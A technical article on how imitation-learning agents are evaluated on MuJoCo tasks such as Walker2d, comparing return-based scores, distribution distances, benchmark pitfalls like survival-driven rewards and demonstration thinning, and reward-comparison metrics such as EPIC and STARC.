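# Evaluating imitation learning: matching the expert's behaviour versus recovering the reward

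## Imitation agents and the ways they are scored

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent from recordings of an expert doing a task. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives from the environment at each step. Imitation learning suits tasks, such as driving a car, that people can demonstrate but cannot write a good reward for. Without that reward, evaluators lack the obvious measure of the agent's performance.

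Walker2d, a standard test task, features a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane inside the physics simulator MuJoCo. At each instant, the figure's state is a list of numbers for its joint angles, height and velocities. The agent responds with an action, here a set of torques at the hips, knees and ankles. A policy is the rule that assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The reward is mostly forward speed, with a bonus for staying upright and a small deduction for effort. An episode ends when the walker falls or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode.

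The expert is whoever or whatever supplies the behaviour to copy, and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions, though some authors reserve the word for a single state-action pair. The expert can be a person, but on Walker2d researchers usually use a synthetic expert. They train a policy by reinforcement learning on the known reward, then record its walking as demonstrations.

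### How agents learn from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the expert's state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. It needs no simulator, but its recordings cover only the postures the expert reached. When a small error puts the walker in a posture outside the recordings, the policy has no examples to follow and errs again. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026), analyses this problem, which is usually called compounding errors.

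Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and then usually trains a policy on it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as a shift from asking how the expert solves the task to asking why the expert behaves that way.

Adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to behave in ways a classifier can't distinguish from an expert's behaviour. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop. The current policy runs in the simulator, and a classifier learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The classifier's output becomes a reward, typically higher for pairs that look more like the expert's, and the policy trains on that reward before the loop repeats. The template is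 Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), known as GAIL. The reward in this loop is only an implicit by-product of telling the two kinds of behaviour apart, whereas inverse reinforcement learning traditionally aims to recover the reward function explicitly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis therefore put the two approaches in separate categories, though many authors group them together.

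### Two meanings of "reward recovery"

It is easy to credit a method with recovering the reward in one sense on evidence for the other. The first sense is return recovery: the imitator's return under the expert's known reward, relative to the expert's own. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, give the usual normalised form, which they call "performance":

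$$\text{score} = \frac{J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{random})}{J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{random})}$$

Here $J$ is the average return over a batch of episodes, and "random" is a policy that acts at random. A score of 1 means the agent's average return equals the expert's. If the average return is 0 for the random policy, 4,000 for the expert and 3,600 for the agent, the score is 0.9.

The formula makes tasks with different reward scales comparable, but it measures agents against their expert, so the same reward can produce different scores. Gavenski and colleagues imagine a task where the optimal reward is 100. An agent that earns 75 scores 1 if its expert also earned 75, but 0.75 if its expert earned 100. They also point out that the score barely distinguishes agents when most of them are near the bottom of the range.

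D4RL, a public collection of recorded trajectories, normalises scores to a fixed scale on which 100 stands for a reference expert. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), the expert data score 113.23 on the Hopper task and 88.42 on HalfCheetah. An agent scoring 95 would therefore be well below its demonstrator on Hopper but above it on HalfCheetah, so papers need to report the demonstrator's score beside the agent's.

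Reward-function recovery is the second sense: how close the inferred reward function comes to the one that produced the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \langle\theta, \phi(s,a)\rangle$. For the walker the features $\phi$ might be speed, height and effort, and $\theta$ holds the weight on each. The error is

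$$\lVert\theta_\star - \hat\theta\rVert_A^2 = (\theta_\star - \hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta_\star - \hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta_\star$ the reference and $A$ a matrix that sets how much each direction of error counts. Their preferred $A$ gives heavy weight to the directions that the demonstrations pin down and little or none to the rest, so a small error need not mean that every weight is right.

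Recovering the expert's return doesn't imply recovering its reward function, or vice versa. A cloned policy can earn the expert's full return without producing a reward function. Even when an estimate of the reward is good, we don't know what return it will lead to until someone trains a policy on it.

### Comparing the behaviour itself

The third option compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's, without using reward. Two statistical objects can be used for this comparison.

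The occupancy measure is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, as a probability distribution. Chirra and colleagues use the discounted version,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s,\,a_t = a),$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. From recordings, an evaluator can approximate it by pooling all the state-action pairs and giving each an equal share of the probability. The expected discounted return is the average reward under $\rho_\pi$ divided by $1-\gamma$. Return is therefore a single number that one can read off the occupancy measure, and many different occupancy measures yield the same number.

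The trajectory distribution is the probability a policy gives to each whole sequence of states and actions:

$$P^\pi(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The occupancy measure discards the order of events. This is harmless for a single policy that depends only on the current state, because such policies correspond one-to-one with occupancy measures. It may not be harmless when the recordings are pooled from several people.

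Comparing two distributions requires a distance, and the choice of distance matters. For example, an expert might take short steps of 40 cm and long steps of 60 cm equally often, while agent A takes the long step 90% of the time and agent B never takes the short one. $P$ denotes the expert's distribution over steps, $Q$ the agent's, and $M$ the average of the two.

| Distance | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
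|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler, expert to agent | $\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ | 0.51 | infinite |
| Kullback–Leibler, agent to expert | $\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$ | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q,M)$ | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Wasserstein | $\min_\theta\sum_{x,y}\theta(x,y)\,d(x,y)$ | 8 cm | 10 cm |

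Total variation is the share of probability on the wrong outcome. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities. It depends on the direction of comparison, and from expert to agent it is infinite if the agent gives zero probability to something the expert does. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, which makes it symmetric and always finite. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In its formula, $\theta(x,y)$ is the mass moved from $x$ to $y$ and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between them. For agent A, 40% of the mass moves 20 cm.

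The measures in the first four rows ignore how far apart the outcomes are. If the long step were 45 cm instead of 60, none of them would change, but the Wasserstein distance for agent A would fall to 2 cm. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) gives the general formula for such measures, called f-divergences, which depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities at each outcome. The two kinds of measure can give very different results. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a distribution that takes the value $n$ with probability $1/n$ and is otherwise 0. As $n$ grows, its total variation distance from a point fixed at 0 approaches 0, while its Wasserstein distance stays at 1, because the rare value moves away from 0 at the same rate as it becomes rarer. A walker that very rarely did something extreme would produce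 the same disagreement between the two measures.

Several training methods already minimise one of these distances, whether or not their users think of them that way. Behavioural cloning is the neatest case. In the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's trajectory distribution to the agent's, the starting state and the physics appear in both and cancel, which leaves

$$D_{KL}(P^{E},P^{\pi}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\ln\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t) - \ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

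The agent has no influence on the first term. Optimising the second term means giving high probability to the expert's actions in the expert's states, which is behavioural cloning. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) derives this equivalence and shows that, apart from a term that rewards randomness, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures.

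An evaluator with only recordings cannot rely on finding exact matches between states. Walker2d's states are lists of real numbers, so two recordings of the same expert will practically never share a state. Treated as raw lists of points, the recordings have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes the same problem in training, where exactly matching a finite sample would forbid the policy every state-action pair missing from that sample. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how close the points are, so it still works on raw samples, but somebody must decide what counts as close.

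### The case for scoring by distance

*Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime* (Dadashi and Hussenot, 2020), a post on Google's research blog, notes that researchers test many imitation methods on synthetic tasks, where the reward is available and return can be used as a stand-in for similarity to the expert. Real imitation problems supply no reward, so the post proposes scoring agents by the Wasserstein distance between the agent's and the expert's state-action distributions. Computing this distance requires only the expert recordings and the agent's own runs, so it can also be used in what the post calls "the true IL setting". The accompanying paper, *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021), likewise calls return a "commonly used proxy of performance" and notes that it is unknown in general.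 The paper also bases a training method on the distance, but the distance can be used to score agents trained by any method.

A similar idea was already current in biology. In *Evaluation metrics for behaviour modeling*, Im, Kwak and Branson (2020) asked whether a model trained by imitation reproduced an animal's behaviour, a question to which reward is irrelevant. They let the model run freely and compared the statistics of its simulated behaviour with those of the animal's real behaviour, as an experimental biologist would compare treated animals with untreated ones.

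Swamy treats the agent's return under the expert's objective as the goal of imitation rather than a proxy, even though the learner never sees that objective. The thesis defines the imitation gap, which it aims to close, as $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, the expert's expected return minus the agent's. Gavenski and colleagues lean the same way when they argue that an imitation agent should learn to accomplish the task and not simply copy actions. Im and colleagues would object to a walker that reaches the expert's speed with a different gait, but Swamy would not.

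Nobody can compute the imitation gap without the reward, so Swamy's remedy is to make the agent match the expert's average on every function in a class broad enough to contain the true reward. This again compares behaviour statistics, which narrows the disagreement about what to measure. Two of the distances in the table have the same form. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives each as the largest gap between two averages over a class of test functions. Total variation uses all yes-or-no functions, and Wasserstein uses all functions whose values differ by no more than the distance between their inputs.

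### What researchers actually report

Imitation agents are still scored most often by return. Gavenski and colleagues reviewed the literature and found 50 different metrics, with reward-based ones used most and distances to the teacher next. They counted 109 uses of quantitative metrics and 10 of qualitative ones, such as asking people whether a video shows a human or a program. Testing was also concentrated in a few environments. Six of the 66, including Walker2d, accounted for more than 80% of all use.

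Newer papers still score imitation agents by reward. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares its method with behavioural cloning and GAIL by cumulative reward on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) reports scores on much the same tasks. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports normalised reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026) studies demonstrators of uneven skill and reports return.

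*SD2AIL* (2025) reports a best return of 5,345 on Ant, a four-legged locomotion task, after training on one demonstration, compared with 4,228 for the demonstrations. That is a better score, but it is harder to interpret as imitation, because an agent that earns about a quarter more reward than its expert must be doing something the expert did not.

These five papers are examples, not a systematic count, and there are exceptions. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for better ways of turning the classifier's output into a reward, and ranked the candidates by the Wasserstein distance between the trained agent's behaviour and the expert's. They reported both this distance and the normalised return. On the game they used for the search, the winning formula cut the distance by 20% relative to GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%.

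## What an expert-level return on a synthetic expert shows

Most of the returns in these papers come from the same experimental protocol. Ho and Ermon used it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and later researchers have kept it with small changes:

1. Train an expert by reinforcement learning on the simulator's own reward.
2. Record a few episodes of the expert's behaviour.
3. Often, keep only every 20th state-action pair, so that an episode of 1,000 steps (the usual limit) shrinks to 50 pairs.
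4. Hide the reward and train the imitator on the pairs that remain.
5. Run the imitator, add up the hidden reward, and normalise the total against the random policy and the expert.

A score can mean different things in different papers. Ho and Ermon trained their experts with the reinforcement learning algorithm TRPO, while Dadashi and colleagues used D4PG, so "expert level" on the same task can mean a different return in each paper. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. They averaged each agent's return over the whole of its training, which favours methods that learn quickly. *RIZE* (2025) plots only the top 25% of episode returns across five training runs. That shows whether a method can reach the expert's level, but an agent that fell over in most of its episodes could still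 look good on the plot.

### Different behaviours can earn the same return

In the version of Walker2d that most of these papers use, the return over an episode of $T$ steps works out as

$$J = T + \frac{x_T - x_0}{\Delta t} - 0.001\sum_{t}\lVert a_t\rVert^2 .$$

The walker gets 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed at each step. The speeds add up to the distance covered, $x_T - x_0$, divided by the length of a step, $\Delta t = 0.008$ seconds. The last term, the deduction for effort, can't exceed 6 points in 1,000 steps because each of the six torques is between −1 and 1. The return is therefore practically the number of steps plus the distance divided by $\Delta t$.

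An agent that walks at 2 metres per second for 1,000 steps therefore earns about 3,000, as does one that sprints at 5 metres per second and falls after 500. The formula also doesn't measure how the legs move, so a walker that drags one foot earns just as much if it keeps up the pace.

The problem is worse on Humanoid, a three-dimensional human figure, because the task gives 5 points per step for staying up. A humanoid that stands still for a full episode earns about 5,000. Dadashi and colleagues point out that other researchers had treated this score as solving the task. Agents that run score above 7,000, which Dadashi and colleagues' own method achieved from a single thinned demonstration.

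Normalising the score doesn't help. If the expert earns 7,000 and a random policy earns close to nothing, a humanoid that never takes a step scores about 0.7. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with no survival bonus, an agent has to run forward to get the same score. Reporting distance and episode length separately would take almost no extra work and would show that the humanoid is standing still, though it still wouldn't show the dragged foot.

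### A learned reward can pay for survival alone

Adversarial methods have a further problem in how they turn the classifier's output into a reward. Let $D(s,a)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Three conversions are common. The first row below is the usual reward for GAIL, and the last comes from a later method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning).

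| Reward | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\ln D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise as behaviour gets more like the expert's, but they differ in sign. The sign matters because the agent gets zero reward after an episode ends. $-\ln(1-D)$ is positive at every step, however unlike the expert the agent behaves, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. With $\ln D$, every extra step adds a negative reward, and a walker can avoid these by falling over, which ends the episode.

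In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much return an agent could earn from the reward's positive sign alone. They used no demonstrations and froze an untrained classifier at $D = 0.5$, so every step gave a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ whatever the agent did. On Hopper, a one-legged counterpart to Walker2d, the agent earned about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning earned with demonstrations. Hopper gives 1 point per step for staying up, so an agent can earn 1,000 by standing still until time runs out.

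*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) uses this result in a broader argument that environments built for reinforcement learning can reveal the goal. In many Atari games, a player who makes the wrong moves gets stuck or dies, so agents that seek only novelty tend to score well without receiving the game's score as a reward. If an agent can do well without being told the goal, doing well is weak evidence that it learned the goal from demonstrations. Shah adds in a newsletter that these environments often have only a few reasonable goals, as in Pong, where you either hit the ball back or lose the point.

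Their alternative was a set of four tasks in the open-ended game Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. The tasks have no reward function. Instead, human judges watch videos of two agents and pick the one that did better, and a rating system turns these choices into scores. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset from the same project, repeats the criticism that most standard benchmarks don't require human feedback to identify the task.

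The strength of the criticism depends on how much of a score survival can explain. On Hopper, a constant reward gets an agent a third of the way to the expert's score, and that reward doesn't favour moving forward, so survival can't account for a score near the expert's. On Humanoid, standing earns 5,000 of the 7,000 points, so the criticism is much stronger.

The positive sign does damage on tasks that the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The expert makes the move from 1 to 2 in half of its steps, and so does the looping agent, so a perfect classifier gives that move $D = 1/2$. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's,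 which gives $D = 2/3$. The expert never goes back, so that move gets $D = 0$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns under $-\ln(1-D)$ are

$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99(1.10) = 1.78, \qquad \text{loop: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.98(0.69) + 0.97(1.10) = 2.44 .$$

Under the learned reward, the loop has a higher return than the direct route, even though the classifier is perfect. For the direct route to have the higher return, the reward for moving from 1 to 2 would have to be less than about 0.02, but it is 0.69. The same thing happened on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as fast as possible. An agent with this reward failed completely, despite 600 demonstrations.

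Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the ending as well. They add an absorbing state, a dummy state that follows the end of an episode and repeats forever, to both the expert's recordings and the agent's. The classifier then scores it like any other state, and the return from the last real step becomes

$$R_T = r(s_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r(s_{\text{abs}}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction is 99, so the reward for having finished has a large effect on the return. If the expert hopper never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data. The classifier therefore gives it a low $D$, and under $\ln D$ falling greatly lowers the agent's return instead of letting it escape further negative rewards. If the expert reaches the block in a few steps, its recordings also contain the absorbing state, and the agent no longer loses reward by finishing. With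 this correction, their method quickly learned both robot-arm tasks.

Orsini and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger scale. In five of their ten tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, episodes vary in length and longer episodes go with better behaviour. On these tasks, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards without the absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared when they added it. They infer that, without the absorbing state, much of the learning was driven more by the sign of the reward than by imitation of the expert. With the absorbing state, AIRL's reward did best on every task with a synthetic expert, and $\ln D$ was only slightly behind.

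So when a paper reports that a new reward beats an old one on Walker2d, a reader should check whether both versions handled the end of the episode the same way. The correction has limits. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that using a single absorbing state can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. In its experiments, a version of the corrected method also needed more practice in the simulator than GAIL did.

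A more direct check is to train one extra agent on a constant reward and report its return with the others. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) notes that a constant can beat either of the one-signed rewards, depending on the environment. An imitator's margin over the constant-reward agent better indicates what the demonstrations contributed than its margin over a random policy.

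### Plain cloning already does well on many of these tasks

A benchmark can only rank methods if some of them fail on it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the usual benchmarks are too easy. They trained synthetic experts in the standard way, gave behavioural cloning 25 trajectories, and averaged the results over seven training runs.

| Task | Expert's return | Cloning's return | Cloning as share of expert |
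|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 | 92% |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 | 103% |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 80% |

The clone's weakest result is on Ant, but both the expert and the clone vary so much on that task that the gap is hard to interpret. HalfCheetah is best read as a tie, since the expert is slightly ahead in the paper's appendix, at 4,515 against 4,388. Overall, a more sophisticated method has little room to improve on these results.

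This is surprising because cloning is supposed to suffer from compounding errors. Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over $T$ steps the loss can be as large as $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that is 1,000, the maximum for the episode, whereas errors that didn't compound would add up to about 1. But if $\epsilon$ is zero, there are no errors to compound. Spencer and colleagues argue that this is possible on the standard benchmarks. The expert is a neural network that acts on the same list of numbers the learner sees, so a large enough network with enough data can copy it. A human driver, by contrast, may react to something the car's sensors never recorded, and no amount of training would then remove the error.

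Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, put this on firmer ground. They consider a learner that uses one policy throughout the episode and whose set of possible policies, $\Pi$, includes the expert's. For a deterministic expert, they prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss, the version that maximises the probability of the expert's actions, falls short of the expert by at most the order of

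$$\frac{R\,\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories and $R$ is the largest possible return. The older bound had an extra factor of the episode's length. When they cloned a synthetic expert on Walker2d and scaled the rewards to remove the effect of length, the shortfall didn't grow as episodes got longer. Strong cloning results on these tasks are therefore what the theory predicts, and they tell us little about experts the learner can't represent.

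Cloning looked worse in earlier papers, partly because they trained it less. Ho and Ermon used two layers of 100 units and stopped when the error on held-out data stopped falling. Spencer and colleagues used two layers of 512 units and 20 million optimisation steps on the MuJoCo tasks. They report that stronger optimisation and different model classes gave reasonable results where cloning had done poorly in earlier papers. Their results don't include Humanoid, though, where Ho and Ermon saw the biggest gap. Cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance on that task, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried.

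The other reason is thinning, the third step of the protocol. Kostrikov and colleagues say that thinning makes the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL on full trajectories. Dadashi and colleagues say it is meant to simulate scarce data, so that cloning drifts from the expert's behaviour and falls short.

Thinning hurts cloning more than adversarial methods because cloning learns only from labelled examples. Thinning removes 95% of them, but the policy must still act at every step. An adversarial method uses the recordings mainly to learn which states the expert visits. Fifty points spread across an episode still represent a repetitive gait fairly well, and the method can generate as much practice data as it needs in the simulator.

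The handicap is artificial because a device that recorded step 20 would also have recorded steps 1 to 19. Arulkumaran and Lillrank, who thinned their own data by the same factor, concede that thinning has little practical justification. Real demonstrations can be scarce, but the natural way to test for that is to supply fewer complete episodes. Thinning also makes papers harder to compare, since eleven thinned demonstrations hold about 550 pairs, while 25 complete ones hold up to 25,000.

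The result seems to depend on how much data is left after thinning. Arulkumaran and Lillrank started from a dataset of a million steps, which would leave about 50,000 state-action pairs. They gave seven methods the same tuning budget on four tasks in PyBullet. This is a different simulator, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. Cloning came first on Ant and HalfCheetah, second on Hopper and last on Walker2D. GMMIL, which rewards the agent for similarity to the expert's state-action pairs without training a classifier, did best overall. The order of the other five methods changed from task to task.

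Recent papers give only indirect evidence on whether these benchmarks still distinguish between methods. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the new method, given 64 expert trajectories, only tied with the best existing ones on Hopper and Walker2d. It was clearly ahead on Humanoid, although over just three training runs. The methods did differ on the easier tasks in how much practice they needed. On Hopper, the new method needed about 60,000 steps, compared with 210,000 for a recent rival. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), which used a single trajectory, several established methods struggled while others did well on some tasks.

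Orsini and colleagues had found something similar in 2021. Techniques that stop the classifier from overfitting made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but they helped on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated hand. Together, these results suggest that when demonstrations are plentiful, final return on the easier tasks is no longer a good way to tell which method is better. It can still be useful when there is only one demonstration or when the simulated body is harder to control.

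Some researchers have moved to other tests. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) describe benchmarking as fragmented and list "toy locomotion tasks" as one of the fragments. Their benchmark adapts recordings of human movement to simulated humanoid robots and measures how closely the agent's joints and body parts follow the recorded paths.

### What the score is still good for

Return takes almost no effort to compute, and anyone with the same simulator and agent can repeat the measurement. Shah and colleagues accept that human judges can't offer this repeatability, because a second panel should produce similar scores but not identical ones. They also accept that judges may weight the wrong things. Return also lets researchers compare a new method with a decade of published results, as long as they check the expert's score and the amount of data.

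A low score is often more informative than a high one. If cloning reaches 92% of the expert's return on Hopper from 25 trajectories, a method that gets half of that from the same data has a problem, though not necessarily in how it imitates. Arulkumaran and Lillrank also trained an agent on the true reward, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm as their imitation methods. On Walker2D, the agent's return was 536, while the demonstrations averaged 1,107. Much of the imitation methods' shortfall on that task could therefore come from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

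The best argument for synthetic experts may be one that the standard protocol ignores. A synthetic expert is a program, so an evaluator can ask it what it would do in any state, including states it never visited. Spencer and colleagues propose using this for the main score, which they call on-policy expert mismatch:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)\}\big].$$

To compute the mismatch, the evaluator runs the agent $\pi$, passes each state it reaches to the expert $\pi^*$, and counts how often the two choose different actions. A mismatch of 0.02 over 1,000 steps means 20 disagreements. On Walker2d, the actions are real-valued torques that will almost never match exactly, so the evaluator would use the squared difference between them instead.

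This score would detect most of the failures above. A humanoid that stands still collects its 5,000 points while acting differently from a running expert at nearly every step. Because the states come from the agent's own runs, the score also detects compounding errors, which a test on held-out expert recordings would miss.

Spencer and colleagues want researchers to share the same expert or fixed set of demonstrations, and to use tasks with adjustable difficulty. They also suggest scoring methods on a scale from well-tuned cloning to DAgger, rather than from a random policy to the expert. In DAgger, the expert repeatedly supplies the right action for states the learner has reached. On this scale, a method that only matches cloning would get no credit.

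Mismatch also has weaknesses. It penalises an agent for walking differently from the expert but equally well, which is appropriate only if the aim is to copy the expert rather than to do the task. The expert's actions become a less reliable guide as the agent strays from the states the expert usually visits. A policy that learned to run may never have practised getting up from the ground, so agreeing with it there means little. Measuring mismatch also requires a working copy of the expert, not just recordings of its behaviour.

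## What recovering the reward function shows

Reward-function recovery is a stricter test than return recovery because it measures whether an algorithm has inferred what the expert was trying to do. It applies to inverse reinforcement learning and to adversarial methods such as AIRL that output an explicit reward. Comparing the inferred reward with the original needs care, because two rewards can look completely different and still lead to the same behaviour.

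### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Consider a world with three states in a row: start, middle and goal. From the start, the agent can wait or move to the middle. From the middle, it can go back or move on to the goal, where it stays for good. The true reward is 1 for the move from the middle to the goal and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert goes straight to the goal, which is optimal under all four of these rewards:

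| | True | Shaped | Copied | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Return for going straight to the goal** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| **Return for pacing between start and middle** | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. A reward that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the expert did only restates the expert's policy.

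The shaped reward seems to punish the agent for reaching the goal. It comes from adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the true reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Here $\Phi$ is 5 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. Along any path, each state's potential goes in on arrival and comes out again on departure, so the additions sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

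Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't change which policy is best.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is just as harmless. So is moving reward between the possible next states of an action, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of these three changes. The copied reward fails this condition because it ranks pacing above waiting, whereas both earn nothing under the true reward.

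Measuring the straight-line distance between rewards gives misleading results. Over the five moves, the distance from the true reward is 8.4 for the shaped reward, 1.4 for the copied one and 1.0 for the zero reward. Yet the shaped reward is the only one of the three that is equivalent to the true reward, and the zero reward contains no information.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

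Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). The first step puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions the evaluator chooses. Any potential-based shaping in $R$ cancels. In the three-state world, with states drawn uniformly and a true reward of 0 for impossible moves, the raw values of the move from the middle to the goal were 1 under the true reward and −4 under the shaped reward, but both become 0.57.

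The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either.

A small EPIC distance bounds regret, the return under the true reward that an agent loses by optimising the inferred reward instead. The bound holds even if the environment's dynamics change, provided the sample covers the transitions that optimal agents would make. It guarantees that regret falls to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to be a good estimate of regret, with a multiplier of at least 1,600 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

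EPIC's main practical weakness is that it needs reward values for moves that never happen, such as a jump from the start straight to the goal. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can be inaccurate for these moves because they lie outside its training data. The problem grows quickly with the number of states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's variant of EPIC adds correction terms so that it can work from samples that cover fewer transitions.

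Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take a different approach. STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances with three steps: put each reward into a standard form, divide it by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. One way to do the first step is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy, $V^\pi(s)$ is its expected discounted return from state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state that the environment produces. Suppose that $\pi$ waits at the start and goes back from the middle. Under the shaped reward, $V^\pi$ is −5 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, and the formula turns the shaped values 4.5, −5 and −4 into 0, 0 and 1. These are the true rewards. With half the straight-line distance as the final step, the shaped reward is at 0 from the true one, the copied reward at 0.05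 and the zero reward at 0.5. The copied reward is close because it pays 1 at every step after the agent arrives, so it too makes the goal by far the best place to be.

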